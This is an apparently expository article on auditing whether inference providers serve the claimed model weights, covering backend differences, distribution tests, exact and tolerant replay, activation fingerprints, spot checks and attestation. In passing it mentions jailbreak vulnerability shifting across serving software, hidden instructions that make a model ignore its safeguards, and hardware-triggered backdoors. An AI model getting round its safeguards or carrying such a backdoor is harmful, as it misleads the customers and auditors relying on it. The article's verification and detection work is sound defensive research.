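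Smaller differences remain without these defaults. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, the same model's scores in transformers, llama.cpp, SGLang and vLLM differed by up to five questions. LMDeploy also broke exact ties between tokens in an unusual way, with a result that depended on the timing of GPU threads. When the researchers made it choose the tied token that comes first in the vocabulary, as PyTorch does, it got seven fewer questions right. There is no reason for either rule to favour correct answers, so the lower score doesn't make the original method better.

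Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026), in *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference Backend*, isolated prompt handling more directly. They ran models of about a billion parameters in Hugging Face's software, first directly and then through LangChain, a toolkit that builds prompts. The weights and kernels were the same, yet Llama 3.2 1B's scores changed by an average of 4.9 points across 14 measures. Switching to vLLM barely affected the Llama and Gemma models but changed Qwen2.5's scores by 2.5 points. The researchers attribute this to vLLM's kernels. But ten of 11 measures changed significantly, which is more than rounding usually causes, so an unmatched default setting seems at least as likely.

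Such differences can also affect safety. When Pape and colleagues changed only the program serving the DeepSeek model, its vulnerability to prompts designed to defeat its safeguards shifted by 8.9 points.

### Anthropic's three bugs

A company can also introduce errors when it serves its own model. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three bugs that intermittently made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, so the same model depends on several sets of software.

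One bug sent some requests to the wrong servers, affecting 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Routing was sticky, so a user's later requests tended to reach the same wrong server. Another bug corrupted outputs on TPUs. The third was in a compiler and could drop the most likely token during *top-k* selection, which keeps only the highest-scoring tokens before the random draw. Across the incident, users saw Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English questions and obvious syntax errors in code.

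Anthropic's 2025 incident involved a compiler bug and misrouted requests. The company closed the incident on 17 September, according to its status page, *Model output quality* (2025). It denied that it ever lowers quality because of demand or server load. A matching hash would not have ruled out the compiler bug, because such a bug leaves the weights intact. The misrouting would have been easy to miss in a small sample because most requests went to the right place.

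### Audits of hosted models

*DiFR* audited five companies that hosted Llama 3.1 8B in November 2025. The researchers first generated answers to 2,000 prompts on their own machines with four versions of the model: BF16, FP8 weights, an FP8 KV cache and 4-bit weights. They scored each token by how far it fell behind the BF16 model's choice. This gave a typical score for each version, which they could compare with the scores of about 500,000 tokens from each company.

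Groq's score fell between the BF16 and FP8-cache versions, and Silicon Flow's was close to the FP8-weight version. Both results fit what the companies advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more from BF16. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older Llama chat template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of their difference. An auditor who hadn't read the outputs might have accused both companies of heavy compression.

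Audits have since become cheaper and broader. *Forty Questions* (2026) covered 104 endpoints, each a particular model at a particular provider, through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosting companies. It asked 96 questions, four times each, for a total of $7.20, and could score 96 of the 104 endpoints. One of its two tests checks which of 94 known models an endpoint's answers most resemble. The other compares the endpoint with the pooled answers of other companies serving the same model, so the auditor doesn't need to run the model. But if most companies share a fault, this comparison will make a company without it look like the exception.

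*You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) found that whether a provider was good enough depended on the task and changed over time. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) reports that providers also differ in how much text they accept and how they report errors. A router can add to this variation by switching providers between requests. In *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, Higton, Tucker and Barrie used OpenRouter to classify sentences from British party manifestos and concluded that open weights and temperature 0 are not enough to make such work reproducible.

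### Comparing the distributions of outputs

Sampled texts from two correct servers will differ, so an auditor has to test whether they come from the same distribution. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, do this by collecting several completions of each prompt from the provider and from a trusted copy of the model. For two completions $y$ and $y'$, they count the positions at which the tokens match:

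$$k(y,y') = \sum_i \mathbf{1}\{y_i = y'_i\}$$

If $P$ is the trusted model and $Q$ is the provider, the distance between them is

$$D = \mathbb{E}[k(P,P')] + \mathbb{E}[k(Q,Q')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(P,Q)]$$

where $P'$ and $Q'$ stand for second, independent samples. Suppose each answer is a single token, and the trusted model picks A half the time and B half the time, while the provider picks A 90% of the time. Two trusted answers match with probability 0.5, two provider answers with probability 0.82, and one of each with probability 0.5. The distance is 0.5 + 0.82 − 1 = 0.32. For identical distributions it would be zero.

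The distance between two finite samples is rarely exactly zero, even when both come from the same distribution. To see how large a distance chance could produce, the auditor can pool the two sets of completions, randomly split them in two many times, and recompute the distance each time. If the real distance is larger than 95% of the recomputed ones, the difference is statistically significant at the 5% level.

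With 25 prompts and ten completions per prompt, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across compressed and watermarked versions of five models. It was much weaker at telling FP16 from FP32, which helps an auditor who wants to detect compression without flagging rounding differences. It detected nearly every swap for an unrelated model, and about three in four swaps between similar Llama models.

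In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints where nine companies served four Llama models. Each audit cost less than $1. Eleven endpoints gave outputs that differed significantly from those of Meta's weights, even though the test counted both FP16 and full precision as acceptable. Outputs from Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B were about as far from the original model's as GPT-3.5 Turbo's were. They were also less varied, so a sampling setting might explain part of the difference.

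A provider could recognise an auditor who sends the same prompt ten times, or answer the repeats from a cache. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, avoid this by sending each of 100 ordinary user prompts only once. They generate 100 answers to each prompt on a trusted copy and score every answer by how unlikely its tokens are according to that copy. For prompt $i$, they then compute where the provider's score $s_i$ falls among the 100 trusted scores $s_{ij}$:

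$$r_i = \frac{\text{number of } s_{ij} < s_i \;+\; U_i \times \text{number of } s_{ij} = s_i}{100}$$

Here $U_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the provider's answer scores higher than 83 of the trusted answers and ties with none, $r_i$ is 0.83. When the models are the same, the values of $r_i$ spread evenly between 0 and 1. When the provider's model chooses unlikely tokens too often, the values bunch towards 1.

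Zhu, Ye and colleagues also considered providers that use a substitute for only some requests, varying that share from none to all and averaging the detection rate across those shares. The average was 39% to 64% for 4-bit weights, depending on the model, and 5% to 13% for 8-bit weights. Because the test raises a false alarm about 5% of the time, it was almost useless for detecting 8-bit weights in two of the three models. It detected hidden instructions that made the model ignore its safeguards much more often, at 86% or more.

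Gao and colleagues' test detected 8-bit weights in its original study, but not reliably in this one. The original study used more completions, longer texts and a higher temperature, which all give the test more variation to compare. The number of samples an auditor needs therefore depends on the prompts and settings as well as the test.

Changing the GPU from an A6000 to an A100 rarely triggered either test, but changing the formatting could. Gao and colleagues' test flagged Hugging Face's version of Mistral 7B every time because the service left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one place. Restoring the space lowered that test's detection rate to 21%. The rank test's detection rate was 19% even without the space.

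Newer tests measure particular behaviours. *AgentProv* (2026) compares how often two services choose each available tool, adding up the squared differences between the frequencies. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) repeats short questions to estimate the probability of each answer, and adds long outputs to check for rare but severe failures. None of these tests can prove that a provider uses particular weights. A pass means only that any difference was too small or too rare to detect with that number of samples.

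### What system_fingerprint discloses

Some providers give customers a code that changes when they update their systems, such as OpenAI's `system_fingerprint`. According to OpenAI's documentation, as quoted on the personal blog tianpan.co (2026), outputs "will mostly be identical" if the fingerprint, seed and other request settings all match. A new fingerprint is a reason to repeat earlier measurements. Outputs can still differ while the fingerprint stays the same, because the server's load can change the order in which numbers are added.

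The fingerprint isn't a weight hash, and it doesn't show which part of the system changed. Fingerprints from two companies can't be compared. The blog described the fingerprint as part of OpenAI's responses in June 2026, but customers may want to check whether their model and interface still return it.

### Deciding which kind of difference it is

1. Choose one provider by name and turn off automatic switching to others. Record the model name, the date and any fingerprint with every response.
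2. Send the same prompts to that provider twice, some hours apart. If its own answers differ as much as the two providers' answers do, the cause may be sampling, load or an update.
3. Set the temperature, top-p, repetition penalty and maximum length explicitly for both providers. If the difference disappears, it came from a default. A provider may ignore a setting, so test an extreme value as well.
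4. Compare the number of prompt tokens that each provider reports with the number from a local copy of the tokenizer and template. One extra token may be a second start-of-text marker, and a few dozen may be a hidden system prompt. If the provider accepts raw text, format the prompt locally and send that instead.
5. For tool calls, read the raw output if the provider offers it. If the model wrote a correct call that is missing from the parsed response, the parser is at fault.
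6. Run the model locally with BF16 weights, FP8 weights, an FP8 cache and 4-bit weights, and compare the provider's outputs with each. The closest match suggests which format it uses. Include long answers, because short ones can hide cache errors.
7. If the provider matches none of these versions, read the answers that differ most. Words in the wrong language or broken code suggest a bug, while fluent answers in a different style suggest another prompt or model. If the provider differs from the BF16 version by no more than a second type of GPU does, rounding is enough to explain it.

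## Checking another party's outputs by recomputing them

The tests for comparing providers use many answers to estimate whether a provider is running the right model. An auditor who has the weights and a record of how the provider ran them can instead recompute the provider's own answers, which is called *replay*. Exact replay requires every bit to match, so the auditor has to reproduce the provider's rounding. In tolerant replay, the auditor accepts small differences if rounding could have caused them.

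Cryptographic proofs could in principle show that a provider ran a model correctly without anyone rerunning it, but they are very slow to produce. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) estimated that one such system would need about 23 days to produce the proof for a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model.

### What exact replay needs on record

Cankaya lists five things that a provider has to record so that someone else can reproduce its bits:

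1. the GPU model
2. the exact weights, in the format in which the server runs them
3. the parallel layout, separately for prefill and decode
4. the versions of the CUDA toolkit, PyTorch, the attention backend and the quantization library, and any custom kernels
5. the batch size at every forward pass

The first four rarely change while a server is running. The batch size changes constantly, but the server can record it as one whole number per pass. If the server mixes prefill and decode in one pass, it must also record each request's phase and length. The list covers only the arithmetic, so the auditor also needs the prompt, the seed and the sampling settings. A server with prefix caching probably has to record the state of its cache too, since Patodiya found that reusing a cache changes the output.

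These records are enough only if no kernel uses atomic additions. Cankaya ran several mixture-of-experts models with contexts of about 120,000 tokens. Qwen3-30B-A3B, GLM-4.6 and a DeepSeek coding model each reproduced their log-probabilities exactly, but Kimi K2 Thinking did not. Cankaya traced the variation to the kernel that expands Kimi's 4-bit weights.

The provider can hash one list of numbers from late in the computation, such as the last layer's hidden state at the last token, instead of storing every intermediate value. The auditor can then recompute that list and compare the hashes. Almost any earlier difference in the computation changes the list, and therefore its hash.

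An exact replay also has to follow the original steps. Feeding a finished answer through the model in one pass (prefill) normally uses different kernels from generating it token by token (decode). When Cankaya replayed generated text in one pass on the same type of GPU, the differences between the two modes hid the effect of the batch size. The auditor therefore has to replay the answer token by token, unless the serving program gives the same bits in both modes, as Vosti does.

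### Reproducing GPU arithmetic on a CPU

An auditor may not have the provider's type of GPU. Cankaya wrote an emulator, a program that runs entirely on a CPU and predicts every bit that a particular GPU would produce. Its profile for each type of tensor core lists how many products the core adds at once and where it cuts off bits. The emulator also rounds values to BF16 wherever the GPU would write them to memory between kernels.

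The GPU's exponentials and square roots don't follow a published rule, so Cankaya ran every possible 32-bit input through the GPU's instructions and saved the results. The table for exponentials takes 4 GB. Once it is built, the auditor can work without the GPU.

cuBLAS's choice of kernel was harder to reproduce, but the library has an interface that reports which kernel it would use for a given matrix shape. Cankaya queried it for the shapes a model needs, which takes minutes, and saved the results in a catalogue of a few megabytes. The kernels in the catalogue added numbers in only four different orders.

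Cankaya tested the emulator on Qwen3-4B, first against CUTLASS. For one feed-forward block and 8,000 tokens, Cankaya compared more than 370 million values on each of three GPUs (an A100, an H100 and an L40) and found no differences. For an attention block on the A100, all 71 million values matched. Runs through the whole 36-layer model also matched on the A100 with inputs of 32 and 250 tokens.

With the catalogue, the emulator also matched cuBLAS, with one exception. On an H100 with 100 tokens, 37.9% of the values from one matrix multiplication differed because cuBLAS used a kernel from the proprietary nvjet family, whose order of addition the emulator doesn't reproduce. The mismatch disappeared at 250 tokens. Until someone works out nvjet's arithmetic, an honest provider with an H100 could fail an exact check on a short prompt.

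This is strong evidence that GPU rounding is predictable, but the full-model test covered one small model and short inputs. The emulator doesn't yet handle mixture-of-experts models, but Cankaya expects that it can, because the code for choosing and combining experts uses only operations the emulator already reproduces.

Badash, Boneh and colleagues (*Hawkeye*, 2026) ran their own tests to work out how tensor cores do arithmetic. To learn which numbers a core adds together, they put large values that cancel each other in some positions and tiny values in the others. Then they replaced the large values with zeros and ran the multiplication again. If the two totals have the same bits, the core adds the positions that held the large values as a group before adding anything else to them. The groups they found on the A100 and H100 match Khattak and Mikaitis's measurements.

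The simulator that Badash and colleagues built from these tests reproduced 100,000 random multiplications of 16 × 16 matrices without a single wrong bit. To recompute the outputs of a provider's server, an auditor has to know which kernels ran as well as which GPU the provider used, which is why Cankaya needed a catalogue. Badash and colleagues write that the auditor needs to know only the GPU, which is true of their own test kernels because they control the order of addition.

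Badash and colleagues have not yet built the simulator into a complete model, and it is slow. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices took 41 to 53 seconds on an Apple M4 Pro chip. At that speed, the multiplications needed to run an 8-billion-parameter model on a 1,000-token text would take more than an hour and a half. They consider this tolerable because an auditor has to reproduce a computation only once.

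### EigenAI: everyone uses the same GPU model

*EigenAI* avoids emulation by requiring the provider and the checkers to use the same GPU model. The customer signs a request that specifies the software container, GPU architecture, driver version, decoding settings and seed. The provider runs the request, signs a receipt containing hashes of the request and the output, and publishes the receipt with the encrypted request and output.

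For a limited time, anyone can challenge the result. If someone does, a committee reruns the request inside protected hardware, and each member votes on whether the new output matches the published one byte for byte. If at least two thirds vote that it matches, the result stands. Otherwise, the provider loses a deposit.

EigenAI tested this with 1,000 prompts on two H100 machines. A combined hash of the prompt, logits and tokens matched in all 10,000 runs. Using a different number of GPUs didn't change the output either, probably because EigenAI builds on llama.cpp, which normally gives each GPU whole layers, so splitting the model across GPUs adds no arithmetic.

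None of the outputs matched between an A100 and an H100, although the logits differed by only about 0.0000001. An honest provider that ran a request on the wrong GPU would therefore lose every challenge. The developers also found that faulty memory made outputs vary, and they now require error-correcting memory. So a failed exact replay proves that something differed from the record, but it can't show whether the cause was dishonesty, a mistake or faulty hardware.

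Cooper and colleagues present ReproFuse as a way to avoid slow replay on a CPU, because its matrix multiplications give the same bits on several types of GPU. But the provider would have to use ReproFuse's kernels from the start, and the results of attention can still differ.

### Tolerant replay: how far a token falls short

Many services mix GPU types and serving programs, and can't offer exact replay. *DiFR* introduces a method called Token-DiFR for this situation:

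1. The provider and the auditor agree on a seed and the sampling settings.
2. The provider generates an answer with its usual software and returns the tokens.
3. The auditor feeds the prompt and the answer through a trusted copy of the model in one pass, which gives the logits at every position.
4. At each position, the auditor uses the seed to work out which token the trusted copy would have chosen, and measures how far the provider's token falls below it.
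5. The auditor averages this shortfall over many tokens and compares it with a threshold from honest runs.

The one-pass calculation in the third step handles three to five times as many tokens per second as generation. The fourth step works because vLLM, like SGLang's deterministic mode, samples by adding random noise to the logits and taking the largest sum. If $z_i$ is the auditor's logit for token $i$, $g_i$ is the noise that the seed gives that token, $T$ is the temperature and $c$ is the provider's token, the shortfall is

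$$\delta = \max_i\,(z_i + T g_i) - (z_c + T g_c)$$

Suppose the temperature is 1 and two tokens have logits of 12 and 11.5. The seed adds noise of 0.3 and 0.9, giving sums of 12.3 and 12.4, so the auditor's copy picks the second token. If the provider returned the first, the shortfall is 0.1. BF16 logits of this size are 0.0625 apart, so two rounding steps would explain it. If the provider returned a third token with a sum of 7, the shortfall is 5.4, far too large for ordinary rounding.

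The auditor's top-k or top-p filter may also exclude a token, which makes that token's shortfall infinite. The method therefore caps every shortfall before averaging. Greedy decoding has no noise term, so no one has to share a seed.

The researchers tested three models on 2,000 prompts each, with the auditor's copy running in vLLM on an H200. In most honest runs, more than 98% of the provider's tokens matched the auditor's. For the two 8-billion-parameter models, about 99% matched, whichever GPU or serving program the provider used. Qwen3-30B-A3B, the mixture-of-experts model, varied more.

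| How the provider ran Qwen3-30B-A3B | Matching tokens | Average shortfall of the other tokens and matches together | Tokens outside the auditor's filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the auditor | 99.9% | 0.00 | 0.01% |
| A100 | 97% | 0.02 | 0.11% |
| Hugging Face's software | 95% | 0.06 | 0.24% |
| FP8 KV cache | 96% | 0.02 | 0.40% |
| 4-bit weights | 93% | 0.05 | 1.14% |
| Wrong seed | 85% | 0.27 | 0.01% |

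The averages in the table exclude the infinite shortfalls. Even with the wrong seed, 85% of tokens matched, because at most positions one token is almost certain regardless of the noise. A high match rate is therefore weak evidence by itself. The honest run in Hugging Face's software had fewer matches than the run with an FP8 cache, and a larger average shortfall than the run with 4-bit weights. The 4-bit run stands out mainly because it produced almost five times as many tokens outside the filter.

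### How many tokens a tolerant check needs

*DiFR* reports detection as an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen faulty batch of tokens scores worse than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The second figure in each cell below covers only thresholds that falsely flag at most 1% of honest batches, on a scale where 0.5 again means guessing. The results are for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

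| Tokens per batch | 4-bit weights | FP8 KV cache | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.978, 0.792 | 0.832, 0.537 | 0.528, 0.499 |
| 300 | 0.999, 0.977 | 0.922, 0.587 | 0.556, 0.498 |
| 1,000 | 1.000, 1.000 | 0.979, 0.718 | 0.624, 0.498 |
| 3,000 | 1.000, 1.000 | 0.998, 0.930 | 0.702, 0.498 |
| 10,000 | 1.000, 1.000 | 1.000, 1.000 | 0.769, 0.498 |

The paper's main result, that 300 tokens are enough to detect 4-bit weights, refers to the first figure. An auditor who must keep false accusations rare should plan on about 1,000 tokens.

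The threshold depends on which runs the auditor counts as honest. When the provider and the auditor both used H200s and the same software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even the small temperature change. When the honest runs of Qwen3-30B-A3B included A100s as well as H200s, their scores varied so much that 10,000 tokens weren't enough. Adding runs from Hugging Face's software made the FP8 cache hard to detect too, though 4-bit weights and wrong seeds could still be detected. For the two smaller models, including these additional honest runs made almost no difference.

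Detection also depends on how the auditor combines the tokens' shortfalls. The researchers simulated a bug that, at 1% of positions, ignored the logits and chose at random between the top two tokens. With mixed honest runs of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average shortfall didn't reveal this bug, but counting only the largest shortfalls separated buggy from honest outputs perfectly with 10,000 tokens. The researchers therefore suggest running several scores side by side, each suited to a different kind of fault.

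If the provider can't share its seed, the auditor can instead measure how improbable each token is under the trusted copy, but detecting quantization this way takes roughly five to ten times as many samples. Speculative decoding requires more records. In one common version, the provider would have to note whether each token was an accepted guess, a replacement for a rejected one, or the extra token after a run of accepted guesses. The researchers describe this check but haven't tested it.

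A tolerant check that needs thousands of tokens applies to a whole batch of answers. It can show that a provider's set-up was probably right across that batch, but unlike a successful exact replay, it can't certify one short answer.

### Fingerprints of the activations

A slightly wrong computation usually produces the same token, so comparing tokens is a weak check on the computation. The activations, which are the values inside the model, change even when the token doesn't, but they take too much space to send in full. In Llama 3.1 8B, the last hidden state alone has 4,096 numbers, or 8,192 bytes per token in BF16. Two methods reduce this state to a short fingerprint that the provider sends with its answer.

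TOPLOC keeps only the 128 largest hidden-state values, once every 32 tokens. Reordering the additions changes large values proportionally less than small ones, because a small value may be what remains after larger numbers nearly cancel. Ong and colleagues compared the exponents of hidden states from generation with those from a later one-pass check. The exponents matched for 99.5% of the 128 largest values but only 91.5% of all values.

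TOPLOC finds a polynomial, in whole-number arithmetic, that passes through all 128 points, with the position as $x$ and the value as $y$. Each of its 128 coefficients takes two bytes, compared with six for storing a value with its position, and the complete fingerprint takes 258 bytes.

The auditor recomputes the hidden state, finds the 128 largest values in its own result, and looks up their positions in the provider's polynomial. For BF16, the check fails if more than 38 exponents differ. It also fails if the mantissas of values with matching exponents differ by a mean of more than 10 units or a median of more than 8. Ong and colleagues tested combinations of A100s and RTX 4090s, one or two GPUs, and three attention implementations. At most 28 exponents differed when the provider was honest. At least 67 differed when the provider had added a hidden instruction to praise tacos, and at least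 125 differed when it had used a different model.

TOPLOC is less useful for detecting small changes in precision. Ong and colleagues found only a narrow margin between FP8 and BF16, and they expect the test to be reliable only if both parties use the same hardware and attention implementation.

Activation-DiFR, the second method in *DiFR*, multiplies the hidden state $a$ by a random matrix $P$ that both parties generate from a shared seed. The matrix has only a few rows, so the fingerprint $f = Pa$ is a short list of numbers. The auditor computes $\hat f = P\hat a$ from its own hidden state $\hat a$ and measures the distance

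$$d = \lVert f - \hat f \rVert$$

Random projections of this kind approximately preserve distances, so a large difference between the hidden states usually gives a large $d$. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999, while Token-DiFR needed 300 tokens.

Activation-DiFR also needs less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy. It needed 0.31 bytes per token to detect an FP8 cache in Llama 3.1 8B with an AUC of 0.999, while TOPLOC needed 0.63. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, with the provider on an A100 and the auditor on an H200, the figures were 7.25 and 32. This comparison used a separate threshold for each case, which makes TOPLOC more sensitive than its original fixed thresholds do.

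Neither fingerprint verifies sampling. A model computes activations for any text it receives, including text it would never generate. Matching fingerprints therefore show that the activations came from running this model on this text, but not that the model's logits and the agreed random draws produced these tokens. *DiFR* recommends combining the fingerprint with Token-DiFR when both the activations and the sampling need checking.

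*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a reasoning model trained with the help of many untrusted computers. These computers generate answers for reinforcement learning and send TOPLOC fingerprints with them. Validators check the fingerprints up to 100 times faster than the computers generate the answers, and they check the sampling and the data separately. They can also save work by checking only randomly chosen batches.

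### Spot checks

An auditor doesn't have to replay everything. Suppose a share $p$ of a provider's records is false, and the auditor picks $k$ records at random. The chance that all of them are correct is $(1-p)^k$, so the chance of finding at least one false record is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

If 0.1% of the records are false and the auditor checks 3,200, the probability of finding at least one false record is $1 - 0.999^{3200}$, or about 96%. The total number of records doesn't matter as long as it is much larger than the sample. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, the auditor needs roughly $3/p$ checks, where $p$ is the fraction of records that are false. That is 300 checks if 1% are false and 30,000 if 0.01% are.

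The formula assumes that the checks are independent. Cankaya gets the 3,200 records by replaying 50 batches of 64 requests. If a wrong setting affected whole batches, as it often would, the auditor would have only 50 independent checks, and the chance of finding a false record would be about 5%.

It also assumes that a check never gives the wrong result. Exact replay comes close to this when the records are complete. A tolerant check that wrongly flags 1% of honest batches would flag about 32 honest batches out of 3,200, when only about three batches are false. The auditor would have to retest the flagged batches with more tokens, or judge the provider by its overall score.

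Cankaya estimates the hardware needed to replay 3,200 requests a day, each 6,000 tokens long, on a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. This would take about three large server CPUs at ordinary speed, and at least ten times as many with emulation. That would be affordable, but only with a fast emulator. At the speed Badash and colleagues measured, the same work would take about 16,000 M4 Pro chips.

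A deposit reduces the number of checks needed to make cheating unprofitable. In *EigenAI*, a provider that gains $G$ from a false answer and would lose a deposit $S$ if caught loses money on average when

$$(1-\pi)\,G < \pi S$$

where $\pi$ is the chance of a challenge. If a false answer saves $1 and the deposit is $999, any chance above one in 1,000 is enough.

### Whether rounding is noise or a signature

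*DiFR* treats rounding differences as noise that a check has to tolerate, and expects this to remain necessary wherever services use varied hardware and software. Badash and colleagues object that tolerance-based checks have no formal guarantee, because nobody has shown that differences below a threshold are always harmless. Cankaya argues that rounding helps the auditor, because the last bits depend on the GPU, the kernels and the batch size, and so act as a signature of the set-up that produced them.

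Some set-ups, such as H100s and H200s, round the same way, so a matching signature narrows the possibilities to a group of set-ups rather than a single one. The signature is also hard to read when the checker recomputes on a different type of GPU, because the hardware difference hides smaller effects, such as that of batch size.

Whether an auditor should require an exact match or tolerate small differences depends on the records and hardware available. If the provider keeps full records and the auditor has the same GPU or a complete emulator, the auditor has no reason to accept even a one-bit difference, and an exact match supports the provider's account of its hardware and software. A customer of a service with mixed GPUs has neither the records nor the means to reproduce the computation exactly, and has to treat rounding differences as noise. Tolerant replay is more practical for most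 auditors today because it already works with ordinary vLLM servers, while CPU emulation of a complete model has worked only for a small one.

Batch-invariant kernels make exact replay easier because the provider no longer has to record the batch size. But they also mean that the numerical signature in the outputs no longer shows the batch size. If an agreement between rival countries limited how many requests a server could process at once, inspectors might want the server to use kernels whose rounding depends on the batch size.

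## Stating what a weight hash guarantees

Suppose a company runs a negotiating agent that uses a language model to read an offer and answer ACCEPT or REJECT. The company publishes a hash of the model's weights and tells a business partner that the agent uses those weights. The partner has tested its own copy of the weights on hundreds of offers. Even if the company is honest, the hash alone doesn't justify the partner's expectation that the company's agent will make the same choices.

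A hash identifies a file, but the server may have loaded a different one. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes agents whose weight hash is on a blockchain, a public record that nobody can easily alter. If someone replaces the weights of a running agent, the record still contains the old hash. A model name is even weaker evidence. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), an account of training DeepSeek models on Huawei's chips, points out that several versions can run under the same name and network address. *AEX* (2026) proposes signing the requests and responses of hosted models, but warns that the signatures are not evidence of exactly which model ran.

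The hash also doesn't show how the developer trained the model. Hatta (2026) notes in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* that someone who receives only the weights can't check whether the published training procedure produced them.

### One set of weights, a family of functions

Even if the server has loaded the right file, the hash fixes only $W$ in $F(W, x, s, E)$. Each execution environment $E$ gives a slightly different function of the prompt and seed, so the hash specifies a family of functions rather than a single one.

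*Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) treats the hardware as a second input to a trained model, alongside the data. The paper's example is a 100 × 100 matrix in which every entry is 0.01, so the squares of its 10,000 entries add up to exactly 1. Computing this sum with a matrix multiplication gives about 0.99999994 on an A100 and about 0.99999905 on an H100.

The family can be large. A company that allows two GPU models, three attention backends and batches of 1 to 64 has 384 combinations, although some give the same bits. Even one machine can produce several members of the family. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which proposes a way to prove that a provider ran a model correctly, set up the same model ten times and got matching weight fingerprints each time. It repeated the same input twice in each set-up, and 4 of the 20 repeats gave different tokens.

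Developers who fine-tune a model run into the same problem. According to *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026), matching the served weights isn't enough to match the served model, because the serving program may store values in another format, limit them differently, or round in another order. The paper's developers compare the training and serving computations and change the training software wherever the two disagree. Otherwise, training would use some of its limited weight changes to compensate for the difference in arithmetic.

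Models with the same weight hash can produce very different outputs. A server can switch its KV cache to FP8 without changing the hash, and *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that this switch changed about 40% of tokens in one comparison. A useful claim about a model's outputs therefore has to specify which environments it covers.

### What attestation adds

Attestation can show which software and data a machine has loaded. It relies on a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area in which a program runs out of reach of the machine's own operating system. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, describes the basic procedure:

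1. When the protected program or virtual machine starts, the hardware computes a hash of its contents, the *measurement*.
2. The hardware signs a report with a key that belongs to that chip. The report contains the measurement and a field for a short piece of data from the program.
3. The customer checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates, then compares the measurement with the expected value.

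On a GPU server, the customer needs evidence about both the CPU and the GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) tests a set-up in which an Intel CPU signs a report about the virtual machine and the Nvidia GPU provides its own report. The GPU releases its session keys only after both reports pass verification.

The measured program can hash the weights as it loads them and put the hash in the report's data field, so the startup measurement doesn't have to include the weight files, which may take up hundreds of gigabytes. Linux can also keep a protected log of the hashes of files that programs open. The server in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* hashes its weights at startup. For every answer, it also signs a statement that ties the output to the weight hash, the inputs and the system prompt.

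The customer also has to know that the report is recent and comes from the machine that is answering. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes the usual solution. The report includes a random number that the customer has just chosen, which rules out an old report, and the key for the current connection, which rules out a report from another machine.

A valid report still shows only which code is running. If that code hashes one file and loads another, the signature will be genuine, but the conclusion about which weights were loaded will be wrong. Someone therefore has to read the source code and confirm that it builds into a program with the reported measurement. Imamura recalls a point from 2004 that a program's hash identifies it but doesn't guarantee what it does. This applies to weights as well.

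Attestation also misses much of the execution environment. The startup measurement can cover all the kernels in the software and the rules for choosing among them, but not what happens later, such as how many requests share a batch, which cached values the server reuses, or which kernel it picks for a particular step. Two servers with identical measurements can give different answers because one is busier.

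The company can fill this gap by having the measured program log these choices and add a hash of the log to each signed answer. It can also turn on a batch-invariant mode and include that setting in the measured configuration. The customer then has to check that the mode works for the model.

These guarantees depend on the hardware's keys staying secret. *πCreds* (2026) notes that chip makers don't promise protection against physical attacks, and that an attacker who extracts a signing key can invalidate the guarantees completely.

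### When every environment gives the same answer

The business partner needs the agent to choose the same word in every environment the company is allowed to use, even if some logits differ. In *Same Text, Different Prediction*, Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) prove a condition that guarantees this.

Let $z_i$ be the logit of token $i$ in a reference environment, and $z'_i$ its logit in another permitted environment. Suppose that no logit differs between the two by more than $d$. If $a$ is the top token in the reference environment and $v$ is any other token, then $a$ can lose at most $d$ and $v$ can gain at most $d$, so

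$$z'_a - z'_v \;\ge\; (z_a - d) - (z_v + d) \;=\; (z_a - z_v) - 2d$$

If $a$ leads every other token by more than $2d$, the right side is positive and $a$ remains the highest-scoring token. If the gap exceeds $2d$ at every step, both systems choose the same first token from the same prompt, then compute the second token from the same text, and so on. Greedy decoding therefore gives the same output in all the permitted environments.

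Suppose the negotiating agent's logits vary by at most $d = 0.05$, so the gap has to exceed 0.10 to guarantee the same decision. For one offer, ACCEPT has a logit of 12.20 and REJECT has 12.00, a gap of 0.20. In the worst case, these become 12.15 and 12.05, and the agent still accepts. For another offer, the logits are 12.08 and 12.00, a gap of 0.08. In the worst case, these become 12.03 and 12.05, and the agent rejects.

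A gap of 0.08 means only that the guarantee doesn't apply. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the agent may well still accept the second offer in every environment. The example also assumes that the logits are in FP16 or FP32. Adjacent BF16 values of this size are 0.0625 apart, so a single rounding step would exceed $d$.

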